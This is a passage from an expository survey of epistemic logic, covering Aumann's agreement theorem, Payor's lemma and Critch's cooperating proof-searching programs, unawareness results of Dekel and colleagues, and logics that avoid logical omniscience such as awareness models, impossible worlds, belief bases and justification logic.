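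Lederman argues elsewhere in the dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* that these hidden assumptions explain Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. The theorem is about two people with the same *prior*, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if they had no information. Each then learns something and adjusts her probabilities. If the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge, the two probabilities are equal.

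The earlier example of the die shows why. Agent a's cells were {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and one cell of the meet was {1, 2, 3, 4}. In both {1, 2} and {3, 4}, a gives a probability of 1/2 to the event that the roll is 1 or 4. The event's probability given {1, 2, 3, 4} is an average of these two values, so it is also 1/2. In general, if it is common knowledge that a's probability for an event is x, then she gives the event probability x in each of her cells within the cell of the meet, so its probability given that whole cell is also x. The same argument applies to b, so both agents' probabilities must equal the event's probability given the whole cell.

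But jurors and scientists often still disagree after years of discussion. Some economists conclude that people must have different priors. Lederman replies that Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of four things: which prior the two people share, that both adjust their probabilities correctly, that both satisfy the KK principle, and that neither relies on false information.

For each of the four assumptions, Lederman describes a case where only that one fails and the two people disagree. In one case, retold here with a die, Arnheim learns only whether the roll is at most 3, and Diotima learns only whether it is at most 2. Whatever Arnheim learns, he gives a probability of 1/3 to the roll being 1 or 6. If the roll is at most 2, Diotima correctly gives this event a probability of 1/2. If the roll is higher, she should give it 1/4, but suppose that she would overestimate the chance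 of a 6 and say 1/2 again.

If the roll is 1, both have adjusted their probabilities correctly from the same prior, yet it is common knowledge that Arnheim's probability is 1/3 and Diotima's is 1/2. They disagree because Diotima would have made a mistake if the roll had been higher. In another of Lederman's cases, neither person has any false beliefs, but one thinks the other might.

These cases show that lasting disagreement doesn't prove that people have different priors. They leave open how often disagreement arises this way, and Diotima's case works only if the error is exactly the right size. Lederman admits that the finite examples feel artificial, but regards the agreement theorems as signs of mistakes in modelling, "not profound discoveries about the structure of our social lives".

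Lederman's remedy is to mark one world in the model as actual and require the assumptions to hold only there. The agents can then satisfy the KK principle, for instance, without it being common knowledge that they do. This works for assumptions about the accessibility relation or the probabilities, but not for logical omniscience. The truth clause for knowledge imposes logical omniscience at every world, so even in these models it is common knowledge that everyone is logically omniscient.

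### Payor's lemma

Necessitation and distribution are also enough to prove a result about groups whose members are computer programs that search for proofs. It depends on a lemma by James Payor. Write □φ for "φ is provable". If □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, then so is x:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
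4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5 by modus ponens.

Löb's theorem gives the same conclusion from □x → x alone, but its proof uses axiom 4 and a self-referential sentence. The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither, so the lemma holds in every normal modal logic.

### Three programs that cooperate

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the lemma to three agents, a, b and c, who each either cooperate or defect. Let A be the sentence "a cooperates", and similarly for B and C, and let x be "all three cooperate". Each agent uses a proof system that extends Peano arithmetic. Write □_a φ for "a's system proves φ", and □_G φ for "all three systems prove φ", which is the counterpart of E_G for provers. Critch assumes that the following are theorems:

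- □_a(□_G x → x) → A
- □_b(□_G x → x) → B
- □_c(□_G x → x) → C

In words, each agent cooperates if it can prove that, if all three systems prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. It follows that all three cooperate. If all three systems prove □_G x → x, then A, B and C are all true by the three conditions, and so is x. So □_G(□_G x → x) → x is a theorem. The operator □_G obeys necessitation and distribution because each of the three systems does, so x is a theorem by Payor's lemma.

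Unlike Gray's generals, these agents reach agreement without sending any messages. But the three conditions have to be theorems, so every system proves them, proves that the others prove them, and so on. In practice, the agents would need to read each other's programs. They must also be bound to act on what they prove. A person could follow the whole argument, see that everyone had promised to meet the condition, and still defect.

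Critch's conditions are stated only as sufficient for an agent to cooperate. Suppose we add that a cooperates *only* if it finds the required proof, and that c's program always defects. Then x is false, and a could prove □_G x → x only by proving that some system doesn't prove x. If all three agents use the same consistent system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency. So a defects and c can't exploit it. But if a's system is stronger and proves that b's is consistent, a can prove that b's system never proves x, and so a cooperates even though c defects.

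The theorem also does not account for the computation needed to find proofs. □φ means that φ has a proof, however long, and no program can search through all proofs. A real program has to stop at some limit, and the limits matter at each line of Payor's argument. At line 2, for example, a proof of x yields a slightly longer proof of □x → x, so an agent must search for proofs of □x → x that are somewhat longer than the proofs of x that □x refers to.

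However, the agent becomes exploitable again if the difference is too large. It can then check every short proof, find that none proves x, and so trivially prove "if x has a short proof, then x". Critch has proposed a bounded form of the lemma without working out the calculations in detail. Suppose there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Then x should have a proof of medium length.

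## What the standard models cannot represent

Real programs and people stop searching for proofs at some limit. A logic can fail to represent such agents in two ways. Its language may have no sentence for some fact about them. For example, the basic language has no operator for thinking about something, so it can't express that Zoe has never thought about dogs. Alternatively, the language may have a sentence for the fact, but one that is false at every world of every model. The basic language can express that Zoe believes p, believes ¬p and doesn't believe q, but no Kripke model makes this true. One can always add operators to a language, but the new sentences may also be false in every model.

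### Contradictions that stay contained

In *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, Gutsche describes a shopper who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves every price. He spends only €100 a year on purchases and believes the subscription saves him money, but it costs €120 a year and saves at most €100. His beliefs are inconsistent, but he doesn't conclude from them that the shop is giving its goods away.

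Suppose the shopper believes p, "the subscription saves money". If his beliefs are closed under deduction, he also believes ¬p, because it follows from the prices. For any sentence q, p → (¬p → q) is a tautology, so necessitation and two uses of distribution give B_a p → (B_a ¬p → B_a q). He therefore believes every q. Adding axiom D, which rules out inconsistent beliefs, doesn't help, because the model then can't represent the shopper at all. Without D, all agents with inconsistent beliefs have the same beliefs, whatever their mistakes were. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, point out that a database with the same weakness would be useless. If it gave two graduation years for one person, and also stated that everyone has only one, any figure for anyone else's salary would follow.

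People can keep a contradiction contained because they don't use all their beliefs at once. In another of Gutsche's examples, Alice finds a restaurant cheap, and thinks that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She expects Bob to find a restaurant cheap whenever she does. But experience has taught her that when Bob calls a restaurant cheap, she finds it expensive. These four beliefs are inconsistent. She may never notice, because she uses the first belief about Bob only to predict his opinions and the second only to interpret them.

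Such agents can even correct themselves without noticing the problem. Gutsche cites experiments with agents that classify objects differently and revise their translations whenever communication fails. Under suitable conditions, they always reached consistent beliefs.

### Equivalent sentences

A student may know that x + a = b without knowing that x = b − a, because nobody has taught him that he can subtract the same quantity from both sides. But if the logic includes the laws of arithmetic, each equation implies the other, so by necessitation and distribution he knows both or neither. In a model, the two equations are true at the same worlds, so no choice of accessibility relation can make him know one without the other.

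### Conclusions that take time

Suppose a student learns at noon that f(1) = 1 and that f(x) = x · f(x − 1) for larger numbers. She works out that f(2) = 2, then that f(3) = 6, and a minute later that f(4) = 24. The basic language has no tenses, so it can't state that she knew the rule before she knew the result. We can add an operator for each moment, with K_a^0 for what she knows at noon and K_a^1 for what she knows a minute later. But if each of these operators is normal, she has nothing left to work out:

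1. K_a^0(f(1) = 1), an assumption.
2. K_a^0(f(1) = 1 → f(2) = 2), from the rule.
3. K_a^0(f(2) = 2), by distribution from lines 1 and 2.

Two more rounds give K_a^0(f(4) = 24). The language can now describe her calculation, but no model can represent it. The same reasoning, with many more steps, implies that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

### A limit on nesting

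Most people lose the thread, Fagin and colleagues observe, when they hear that Dean doesn't know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows who carried out the Watergate burglary. Suppose agent a can follow two levels of "she knows that he knows" and no more, so that she knows no sentence with three or more nested knowledge operators. A normal logic rules her out:

1. (p ∧ q) → p, a tautology.
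2. K_b K_c K_b(p ∧ q) → K_b K_c K_b p, by three rounds of necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. K_a(K_b K_c K_b(p ∧ q) → K_b K_c K_b p), by necessitation from line 2.

Longer chains of operators work in the same way, so no limit is possible.

A Kripke model can make a nested knowledge claim false. In the dinner model, b doesn't know that a knows, because he can't tell whether a has read the e-mail. But people can also lose track of nested claims when they have no such doubt about the facts. When a goat walks into the room in full view, someone may be certain that everyone has seen it and still be unable to follow the fifth level of nesting. A Kripke model in which the goat's presence is public can't represent this, because in that model she knows every level.

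One could instead ban long chains of operators from the language. Suzuki and Kaneko (2002) use a logic of "shallow depths" in *Bounded interpersonal inferences and decision making*, which admits only certain chains. But Arthaud and Rinard (2023) point out in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* that agents in such a logic can't reason about their own limits or each other's. A player might need to consider a partner's limits before relying on them to follow a complicated bluff.

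### Unawareness

The economist Oliver Hart, while having a house built, didn't foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway he had planned. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses this example to separate unawareness from ordinary ignorance. Hart didn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he *knew* he didn't know about them. Unawareness therefore violates negative introspection, and several economists had hoped to represent it by dropping that axiom.

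Their models resemble a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a human intruder comes at night, the dog barks. If a strange dog comes, the cat howls. One night both animals are silent, and Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson doesn't see the significance of the silence. There are three worlds:

- h: there is a human intruder, the dog barks, and Watson leaves open only h;
- d: there is a canine intruder, the cat howls, and Watson leaves open only d;
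- n: there is no intruder, and Watson leaves open h, d and n.

Let p be "there is a human intruder". At n, Watson doesn't know p. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know p, because he considers h possible, and at h he knows p. He likewise lacks knowledge at every further level of "he knows that he doesn't know". One possible definition of unawareness is this complete lack of knowledge, which would make him unaware of p only at n.

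The sentence "Watson is unaware of p" is true only at n. Watson doesn't know it at any world, so at every world he knows that he doesn't know it. By the same definition, he is therefore aware of it. So at n he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of the intruder. Dekel and colleagues find this completely unreasonable.

They therefore leave unawareness undefined and only require it to satisfy three conditions. Write U_a φ for "agent a is unaware of φ":

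- *Plausibility*, U_a φ → (¬K_a φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ): if she is unaware of φ, she doesn't know φ, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- *KU introspection*, ¬K_a U_a φ: she never knows, of a particular φ, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*, U_a φ → U_a U_a φ: if she is unaware of φ, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The plausibility principle depends on taking "unaware" to mean that the possibility hasn't occurred to the agent. A doctor who practised long before AIDS appeared was unaware of it in this sense. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but she would then have been aware of the question. KU introspection allows Hart to know that he has probably overlooked *something*, but not that he is unaware of the driveway regulations, because to know that he would already have to have thought of them. AU introspection extends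 the same idea, since he can't consider whether he is unaware of the regulations without considering the regulations.

The theorem's first half is that, with necessitation, nobody is unaware of anything:

1. U_a φ → U_a U_a φ, AU introspection.
2. U_a U_a φ → ¬K_a ¬K_a U_a φ, by plausibility, with U_a φ in place of φ.
3. ¬K_a U_a φ, KU introspection.
4. K_a ¬K_a U_a φ, by necessitation from line 3.
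5. ¬U_a φ, from lines 1, 2 and 4.

The second half shows that, even if we give up necessitation, an agent who is unaware of some φ knows nothing if she is still monotonic, meaning that she knows whatever follows from any single thing she knows. By line 3, ¬K_a U_a φ is true at every world, and so is a tautology t, so in a model she knows both or neither. By lines 1 and 2, if she is unaware of φ, she doesn't know ¬K_a U_a φ, and so doesn't know t. But every sentence entails t, so if she knew anything at all, she would know t. She therefore knows nothing, and Hart, who overlooked the regulations, wouldn't even know that he was having a house built.

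Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the standard form of necessitation should be dropped because unawareness violates it, and proposes a revised version. By the theorem's second half, however, this can't be the only change if the agent is still monotonic and the three conditions hold. A monotonic agent also can never discover that she doesn't know a tautology t if T holds, as it does in *Knowing that you do not know everything*. If she knew that she didn't know t, then by T she wouldn't know it, but by monotonicity she would, since every proposition implies t.

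Dekel and colleagues show that an agent who satisfies neither necessitation nor monotonicity can be unaware of one thing while knowing another. But the agent in their example is aware of a tautology and doesn't know it. They consider this unacceptable, because anyone who is aware of φ should know that φ implies φ. Adding this requirement, which they call *weak necessitation*, makes unawareness trivial again. As before, an agent who is unaware of φ doesn't know the tautology t. All tautologies are true at the same worlds, so she doesn't know "ψ implies ψ" for any ψ. By weak necessitation she is therefore unaware of every ψ, and by plausibility she knows nothing.

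### Must the conditions hold at every world?

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem assumes the three conditions hold at every world, although the arguments for them concern only real situations. The conditions themselves count against this assumption, because if Hart is unaware of φ, lines 1 and 2 imply that he leaves open a world where K_a U_a φ is true, and KU introspection fails at that world. Fritz and Lederman therefore allow worlds that describe no real situation and only represent what the agent doesn't know at a real one. They prove that unawareness is then possible in a Kripke model.

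For example, suppose that in the model Watson is unaware, at both n and h, of exactly the sentences that are true at h and false at d. Then all three conditions hold at n, and he is unaware there of the human intruder. But at h he knows there is a human intruder while being unaware of it. This is harmless if h is used only to describe the silent night, but then the same model can't describe a night when the dog barks.

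Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result, which needs assumptions only at the actual world. Suppose that anyone aware of ¬φ is aware of φ, and that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both halves. If an agent in a standard model is aware of any φ at all, she is aware of every ψ:

1. φ is true at the same worlds as φ ∧ t, so she is aware of φ ∧ t, and therefore of t.
2. t is true at the same worlds as ¬¬t, so she is aware of ¬¬t, and therefore of ¬t.
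3. ¬t is true at the same worlds as ¬t ∧ ψ, since both are true nowhere, so she is aware of ¬t ∧ ψ, and therefore of ψ.

Fritz and Lederman respond that "aware" has at least three meanings: attending to something, having the concepts to think about it, and being able to process it. Before Holmes mentions that the dog did nothing in the night, a police inspector has the concepts to think about this fact but isn't attending to it. They argue that in two of these three senses, being aware of a conjunction doesn't require being aware of its conjuncts.

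This is hard to accept for concepts if awareness concerns sentences. King William III could grasp the sentence about France but not the equivalent conjunction that mentioned nuclear war. The difficulty in his case comes from treating equivalent sentences alike.

### Which assumption excludes what

Fagin and colleagues describe models, called *syntactic structures*, in which each world comes with an arbitrary list of the sentences that each agent knows there. If the lists also cover belief and unawareness, they allow everything that this section has shown to be impossible in a normal logic. One can then add one principle at a time and see what it excludes:

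| Feature | Necessitation alone | Distribution alone | Closure under equivalence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained contradictions | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Knowing only one of two equivalent sentences | excluded for theorems | allowed | excluded |
| Knowing p and p → q before knowing q | excluded if q is a theorem | excluded | excluded if q is equivalent to p or to p → q |
| A limit on nesting | excluded | allowed | excluded for anyone who knows something |
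| Unawareness, with the three conditions | excluded | allowed | allowed, but not with weak necessitation |

Contradictory beliefs spread because of distribution, though no single principle is enough to make them spread. With only necessitation and closure under equivalence, someone can believe p and ¬p and little else. Distribution and closure under equivalence together rule this out. The sentence ¬p → (p ∧ q) is equivalent to p, so anyone who believes p believes it. If she also believes ¬p, then by distribution she believes p ∧ q, for any q.

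The distribution axiom can hold for an agent who can follow only two levels of nesting, because q is part of p → q and so is never more deeply nested. Arthaud and Rinard therefore keep this axiom unchanged for agents of limited depth, and restrict necessitation and both introspection axioms. Dropping necessitation would not be enough to limit depth if knowledge were still closed under equivalence. Let δ be a sentence with twenty nested operators. Then p is equivalent to p ∧ (δ ∨ ¬δ), so anyone who knows p would also know a sentence with twenty levels.

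Closure under equivalence is also the principle that remains when the possible-worlds approach drops the other two. Neighbourhood models need not satisfy those two, but whether an agent knows a sentence still depends only on the set of worlds where it is true. Fagin and colleagues prove that the tautologies, modus ponens and closure under equivalence yield every sentence that is valid in all such models. Syntactic structures also have worlds but exclude nothing, so the exclusions in the last column come from letting the set of worlds where a sentence is true determine whether the agent knows it.

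Dekel and colleagues call this assumption *event sufficiency*, and suggest that the fault may instead lie with the assumption that every world makes each sentence either true or false. In a standard model, the worlds are both the modeller's descriptions of how things might be and the agent's. Hart's picture of the possibilities left out the regulations, so "the regulations forbid the driveway" should be neither true nor false at the worlds he considered possible. According to *A Logic of Inability* (2026), researchers developed new models that could represent unawareness because standard models cannot.

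## Logics for agents who reason imperfectly

Leo believes that it is Sunday (p), and that if it is Sunday, the shop is shut (p → q). He hasn't inferred that the shop is shut (q), so he doesn't believe it, and he sets off for the shop. Syntactic structures can represent Leo's beliefs, which Kripke models cannot, but they only list those beliefs and don't explain why q is missing. Logicians have therefore tried other truth clauses for belief, which give different explanations of why Leo doesn't believe q.

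### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, started from the idea that people can't have beliefs about something they aren't aware of. Their approach keeps the Kripke model and adds a filter. B_a now stands for implicit belief, with its usual truth clause, and a new operator X_a stands for explicit belief. For each world, the model also lists the sentences that a is aware of there:

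X_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is both true at every world that a leaves open at w and on a's awareness list at w.

A model with one world is enough to describe Leo. Let p and q both be true in that world, and let his list contain p and p → q but not q. Leo then believes q implicitly but not explicitly.

The usual closure principles still hold, but only for formulas the agent is aware of. If she explicitly believes φ and φ → ψ, and is aware of ψ, she also explicitly believes ψ. She also explicitly believes any theorem she is aware of. The list of formulas she is aware of can be arbitrary, so it may include "φ or ψ" but not "ψ or φ". Fagin and colleagues illustrate why order can matter with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which is easier to work out if the 0 comes first.

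"Aware" can mean that the agent has the concepts in a sentence, or that she can work out whether the sentence is true in the time available. On the first reading, anyone aware of p → q is also aware of q, because q is part of it. Knowledge is then closed under known implication again, which rules out an agent like Leo. This reading suits King William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, but not Leo, who knows what a shut shop is.

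Kubyshkina and Petrolo use topics to analyse the king's case. Every atomic sentence has a topic, and the topic of a longer sentence combines the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant of whether φ if she doesn't grasp φ's topic, or if she leaves open both a world where φ is true and one where it is false. The king is therefore ignorant of the sentence that mentions nuclear war, but not of the equivalent one that doesn't. Leo grasps every topic, so by this clause he isn't ignorant of whether the shop is shut.

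Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, object that the filter also allows too much to count as explicit knowledge. In their example, students must say in an exam whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof uses the fact that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles. One student isn't aware of this fact, so she can't find the proof. But the answer follows from what she implicitly knows, and she is aware of the answer because it appears in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's clause, she therefore explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees.

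Kubono and Tojo's remedy is a second way of being unable to tell worlds apart. If two worlds differ only in sentences the student isn't aware of, they look the same to her. Take three worlds:

- w, the actual world, where the angle is 30 degrees and the intermediate step she is unaware of is true;
- v, where the angle is 30 degrees but that step is false;
- u, where the angle isn't 30 degrees.

She can't tell w from v, because they differ only in the step. Without that step, nothing rules out u, so she can't tell v from u either. She now explicitly knows something only if it is true at every world she can reach through links of both kinds. These worlds include u, so she doesn't explicitly know the answer.

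This repair works well for people who lack a premise, but not for Leo, who is aware of both premises and the conclusion. Kubono and Tojo set such cases aside, including that of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate.

### Frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern's logic of *local reasoning* treats an agent as a "society of minds". A politician may believe in a balanced budget when thinking about debt, and in much higher spending when thinking about schools. Instead of one set of worlds that the agent leaves open, the model has several, one for each frame of mind:

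B_a φ is true at w if and only if a has at least one frame of mind at w in which φ is true at every world she considers possible.

Suppose Leo has one frame of mind for the calendar and another for the shop, and let p be "it is Sunday" and q be "the shop is closed". In the first frame of mind, he leaves open every world where p is true, including one where the shop is open, so he believes p but not q. In the second, he leaves open every world where p → q is true, including one where it isn't Sunday and the shop is open, so he believes p → q but not q.

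Beliefs in different frames of mind no longer combine, so he can believe p in one and ¬p in another without believing everything. If he pooled his frames of mind, as members of a group pool their knowledge, only worlds where p and q are both true would remain, and he would believe q.

A model that gives an agent several frames of mind fits someone who keeps two subjects apart, such as a woman who uses one set of beliefs to predict her friend's opinions about restaurants and another to interpret them. But the agent is still logically omniscient within each frame of mind.

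Neighbourhood models drop more assumptions about how agents reason. Such a model lists sets of worlds for each agent at each world, and B_a φ is true at w if and only if the set of worlds where φ is true is on a's list at w. If we list for Leo only the set where p is true and the set where p → q is true, he believes no tautologies, and he needn't believe "p or r" for an unrelated r. But an agent who believes a formula must also believe every logically equivalent formula, so these models still cannot represent the student with the two equations.

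### Impossible worlds

In 1975, Hintikka and Veikko Rantala kept the original truth clause, on which an agent believes whatever is true at every world she leaves open, but allowed some of those worlds to be impossible. In the most liberal version, an arbitrary list determines which sentences are true at an impossible world. Suppose Leo leaves open the actual world, where p and q are true, and an impossible world whose list contains only p and p → q. Both listed sentences are true at both worlds, so he believes them, but he doesn't believe q because it isn't on the list. Validity still means truth at every *possible* world, so the logic of the connectives doesn't change.

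If the lists are arbitrary, no closure principle holds. Making the impossible worlds obey a weaker logic restores some closure. In a version that Fagin and colleagues describe, a world can make a sentence and its negation both true, or make neither true. Anyone who believes p and p → q must then believe "q, or else p is both true and false". To represent Leo, the model has to include a world he considers possible where it both is and isn't Sunday, which is a strange way to describe a man who has merely not thought about the shop.

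Rantala's own impossible worlds, called *urn models*, differ from possible worlds in how they treat the quantifiers "all" and "some". Checking a quantified sentence is like drawing objects from an urn, and in an urn model the contents may change between draws. Someone who makes too few draws may not be able to tell such a world from a possible one. Hintikka argued that these were the worlds his theory needed. But urn models can't represent Leo's mistake, because it involves no quantifiers and the connectives keep their ordinary meaning.

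Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give a simpler way to construct impossible worlds. Suppose Alice wonders which of k large numbers are prime. She considers 2^k worlds, one for each combination of answers, without specifying how multiplication works in each. Only one of these worlds is possible, but she can't tell which. As she calculates, she rules out more of them.

The same method produces unintended contradictions. Suppose a rule book permits female students to play a sport but forbids female faculty members from playing it. Someone who pictures the cases by applying each rule mechanically will include a woman who is both a student and a faculty member, and who is therefore both permitted and forbidden to play.

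### Belief as a stored list

All these models start from worlds. Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, start instead from a *belief base*, which is a stored list of sentences, and work out the worlds from it:

- X_a φ is true if and only if φ is on a's list.
- B_a φ is true if and only if φ is true at every state, among those that the agents' shared background information allows, where everything on a's list is true.

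Leo's list contains p and p → q. He doesn't explicitly believe q, but he implicitly believes it because q is true in every state that fits his list.

Implicit belief obeys distribution and necessitation, and explicit belief implies implicit belief. Explicit belief obeys no closure principle, since a list may contain "p and q" but neither p nor q. Belief bases are no better than syntactic structures in this respect. Their advantage is that accessibility is not an independent part of the model. An awareness model has to specify both the worlds and the awareness list, whereas in a belief base model the list determines everything except the background. Song (2022) also computes awareness from the belief base, in a logic whose satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete, like that of the basic epistemic logic for several agents.

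Lists can contain sentences about other agents' lists. Lorini and Romero have in mind robots that help people. Such a robot should distinguish what a person believes from what she could work out, because she may need reminding of the latter. Belief bases are also easy to update. When an agent privately learns something, one adds a sentence to that agent's list. The usual methods instead copy the whole Kripke model, with one copy for the agent who has learned it and one for those who haven't, so a series of private messages makes the model grow exponentially.

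### Common belief over stored lists

Suppose everyone in Leo's family has his two beliefs on their lists, but none of them has concluded that the shop is shut. Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, distinguish two notions of common belief. It is common belief in the family that the shop is shut under one notion but not the other.

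*Implicit* common belief applies the usual endless iteration to implicit belief. If the family's lists are part of the shared background, it is implicit common belief that the shop is shut, because each person's list implies it, each person's list together with the background implies that everyone's list implies it, and so on. The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule still hold, but the logic still isn't compact, and testing satisfiability can still take exponential time.

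*Explicit* common belief, written ▽_G φ, needs only two entries on each list:

▽_G φ is true if and only if every member of G has both φ and the sentence ▽_G φ on her list.

Nobody in the family has q on a list, so q isn't explicit common belief. But explicit common belief implies implicit common belief. If ▽_G φ is true, every member has both φ and ▽_G φ on her list, so she implicitly believes both. By the induction rule, φ is then implicit common belief.

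Explicit common belief applies the fixed-point definition to the beliefs people have stored, which makes it much less mysterious how finite minds could satisfy that definition. Its logic is also simpler. It is compact and strongly complete, and testing whether a formula is satisfiable takes only polynomial memory.

However, explicit common belief in φ doesn't imply that agent a explicitly believes that agent b explicitly believes φ, because the sentence "b has φ on her list" needn't be on a's list. That sentence follows from another that is on a's list, so she could work it out, but she may not have. Lewis took a similar view of his endless series.

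In Lorini and Rapion's example, which resembles that of the drivers near the Channel Tunnel, two robots meet in a narrow passage and will collide unless both keep right or both keep left. Each obeys an instruction if it believes that the other is obedient too, and all this is explicit common belief. If someone publicly tells them to keep right, it becomes implicit common belief that both will. The model represents a public instruction by adding the instruction to both robots' lists, and then adding the sentence that the instruction is explicit common belief. It therefore assumes that an announcement succeeds in being public, as the friends on the bad telephone line wrongly did.

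### Reasoning that takes time

Leo's list doesn't change by itself, but Leo may work out at any moment that the shop is shut. In the *step logics* that Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed around 1990, an agent's beliefs have a time index. Write X_a^n φ for "a explicitly believes φ at step n". The beliefs at step n + 1 are those that follow from the beliefs at step n by a single use of one of the agent's rules, along with the earlier beliefs she keeps. With modus ponens as a rule, this gives

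(X_a^n φ ∧ X_a^n(φ → ψ)) → X_a^(n+1) ψ.

Leo believes p and p → q at step 0, but believes q only at step 1. Closure holds from one step to the next, but not within a step. This logic also fits the student who works out the values of f one at a time.

An agent who draws every available conclusion at each step soon has too many. If one of her rules lets her join any two beliefs with "and", ten beliefs become 110 after one step and more than 12,000 after two, nearly all of them useless. A realistic agent has to choose which conclusions to draw, and the rules don't determine that choice.

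In the models of *algorithmic knowledge* that Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced in 1994, the agent has an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when given a sentence, and K_a φ is true if and only if the answer for φ is "yes". If Leo's algorithm only looks sentences up in his memory, it answers "yes" for p and for p → q, and "?" for q. An algorithm is *sound* if it answers "yes" only to sentences that are true at every world the agent leaves open, and "no" only to sentences that are false at one of them. No closure principle holds for all algorithms, or even for all sound ones.

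Halpern and Pucella apply this to computer security. In a standard description by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an attacker can split a message into its parts and can decipher it if she has the key, but she can't break the code in any other way. These rules define an algorithm that searches for a way to extract a given message from what she has intercepted. She "knows" that she has the message exactly when the search succeeds. Here the analyst wants to study the limits on her reasoning, and the rules describe them exactly.

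### Reasons and the length of proofs

*Justification logic*, which grew out of Sergei Artemov's work on proofs in the 1990s, replaces "a believes φ" with t:φ, "t is a reason for φ". Reasons combine by an axiom that resembles distribution:

s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ).

Vromen's version of Lewis's theory combines reasons in this way. Let t be Leo's calendar and s the notice on the shop door. Then t:p and s:(p → q) are true, and so is (s·t):q, but neither t nor s alone needs to be a reason for q. In Melvin Fitting's models, t:φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world the agent leaves open at w and t counts as evidence for φ at w. This is the awareness clause with a separate list for each reason.

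If believing something means having *some* reason for it, Leo believes that the shop is shut, and closure holds in full again. A model of Leo has to limit the length of the reasons he has put together. If the limit allows s and t but not s·t, he does not believe that the shop is shut, which is the right result.

In 2006, Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for omniscience based on this connection with length. A system avoids omniscience if, for every valid claim that φ is known, φ has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that claim.

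The standard logics almost certainly fail:

1. K_a φ is valid exactly when φ is valid.
2. K_a φ is only one symbol longer than φ.
3. So to pass the test, every tautology would need a proof of polynomial length.
4. A proof system with such proofs exists only if NP is closed under complement, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Justification logics pass the test because a valid claim t:φ contains the reason t, from which one can rebuild a proof of φ. If φ has only long proofs, t must also be long.

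Unlike the other repairs, the test takes into account that a short claim to know a theorem can hide an enormous amount of work. But it assesses how an agent's knowledge is written down in a logic, so an agent with a reason for every theorem, however long, would pass, although nobody would call her limited. The test also covers only logically valid claims, so it does not apply to Leo's two beliefs, which are about a particular day and a particular shop.

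### Evidence on a budget

Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, put a price on evidence. Their models build on the same topological approach as Baltag and colleagues' account of the murder trial. Each piece of evidence is a set of worlds, and the model records which resources are enough to obtain it. The operator F_r φ means that evidence for φ is available with resource r. Two of their conditions matter most here:

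- If r is enough for one piece of evidence and s is enough for another, then r and s together are enough for the two combined.
- If r is enough for a piece of evidence, it is also enough for any weaker evidence.

Suppose Leo can get evidence for p by checking the calendar, which takes 2 minutes, and evidence for p → q by reading the notice on the shop door, which takes 3. If he has no faster way to find out, he can get either piece of evidence in 3 minutes, but he needs both, and so 5 minutes, for q. Times don't always add up like this. If all the evidence comes from watching one stream of data, anyone who has seen the first three symbols has already seen the first two, so seeing the first two adds no time. Majer and colleagues cover both cases with an abstract algebra of resources, which can also represent security clearances.

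This describes Leo before he has looked. Once he has paid for both pieces of evidence, the second condition makes everything that follows from them free, so the budget limits his observations but not his reasoning. Majer and colleagues allow tautologies to have a cost, and mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But all tautologies are true at the same worlds, and any evidence is at least as strong as a tautology. An agent who can afford some piece of evidence can therefore afford every theorem, including one that took centuries to prove.

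### What still separates the repairs

The table shows which principles each approach guarantees for belief. "Awareness of concepts" means the agent is aware of exactly the sentences whose atomic parts she is familiar with. The budget is fixed and covers at least some evidence, and costs are added together.

| Approach | All theorems | Known implication | Splitting conjunctions | Joining conjunctions | Logical equivalence |
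|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, any list | no | no | no | no | no |
| Awareness of concepts | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Local reasoning | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Neighbourhood models | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Impossible worlds, any list | no | no | no | no | no |
| Belief base (explicit belief) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Algorithmic knowledge | no | no | no | no | no |
| Some reason, of any length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
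| Fixed budget | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

A fixed budget has the same row in the table as local reasoning because their truth clauses have the same form. Each piece of evidence within the agent's budget plays the role that a frame of mind plays in local reasoning.

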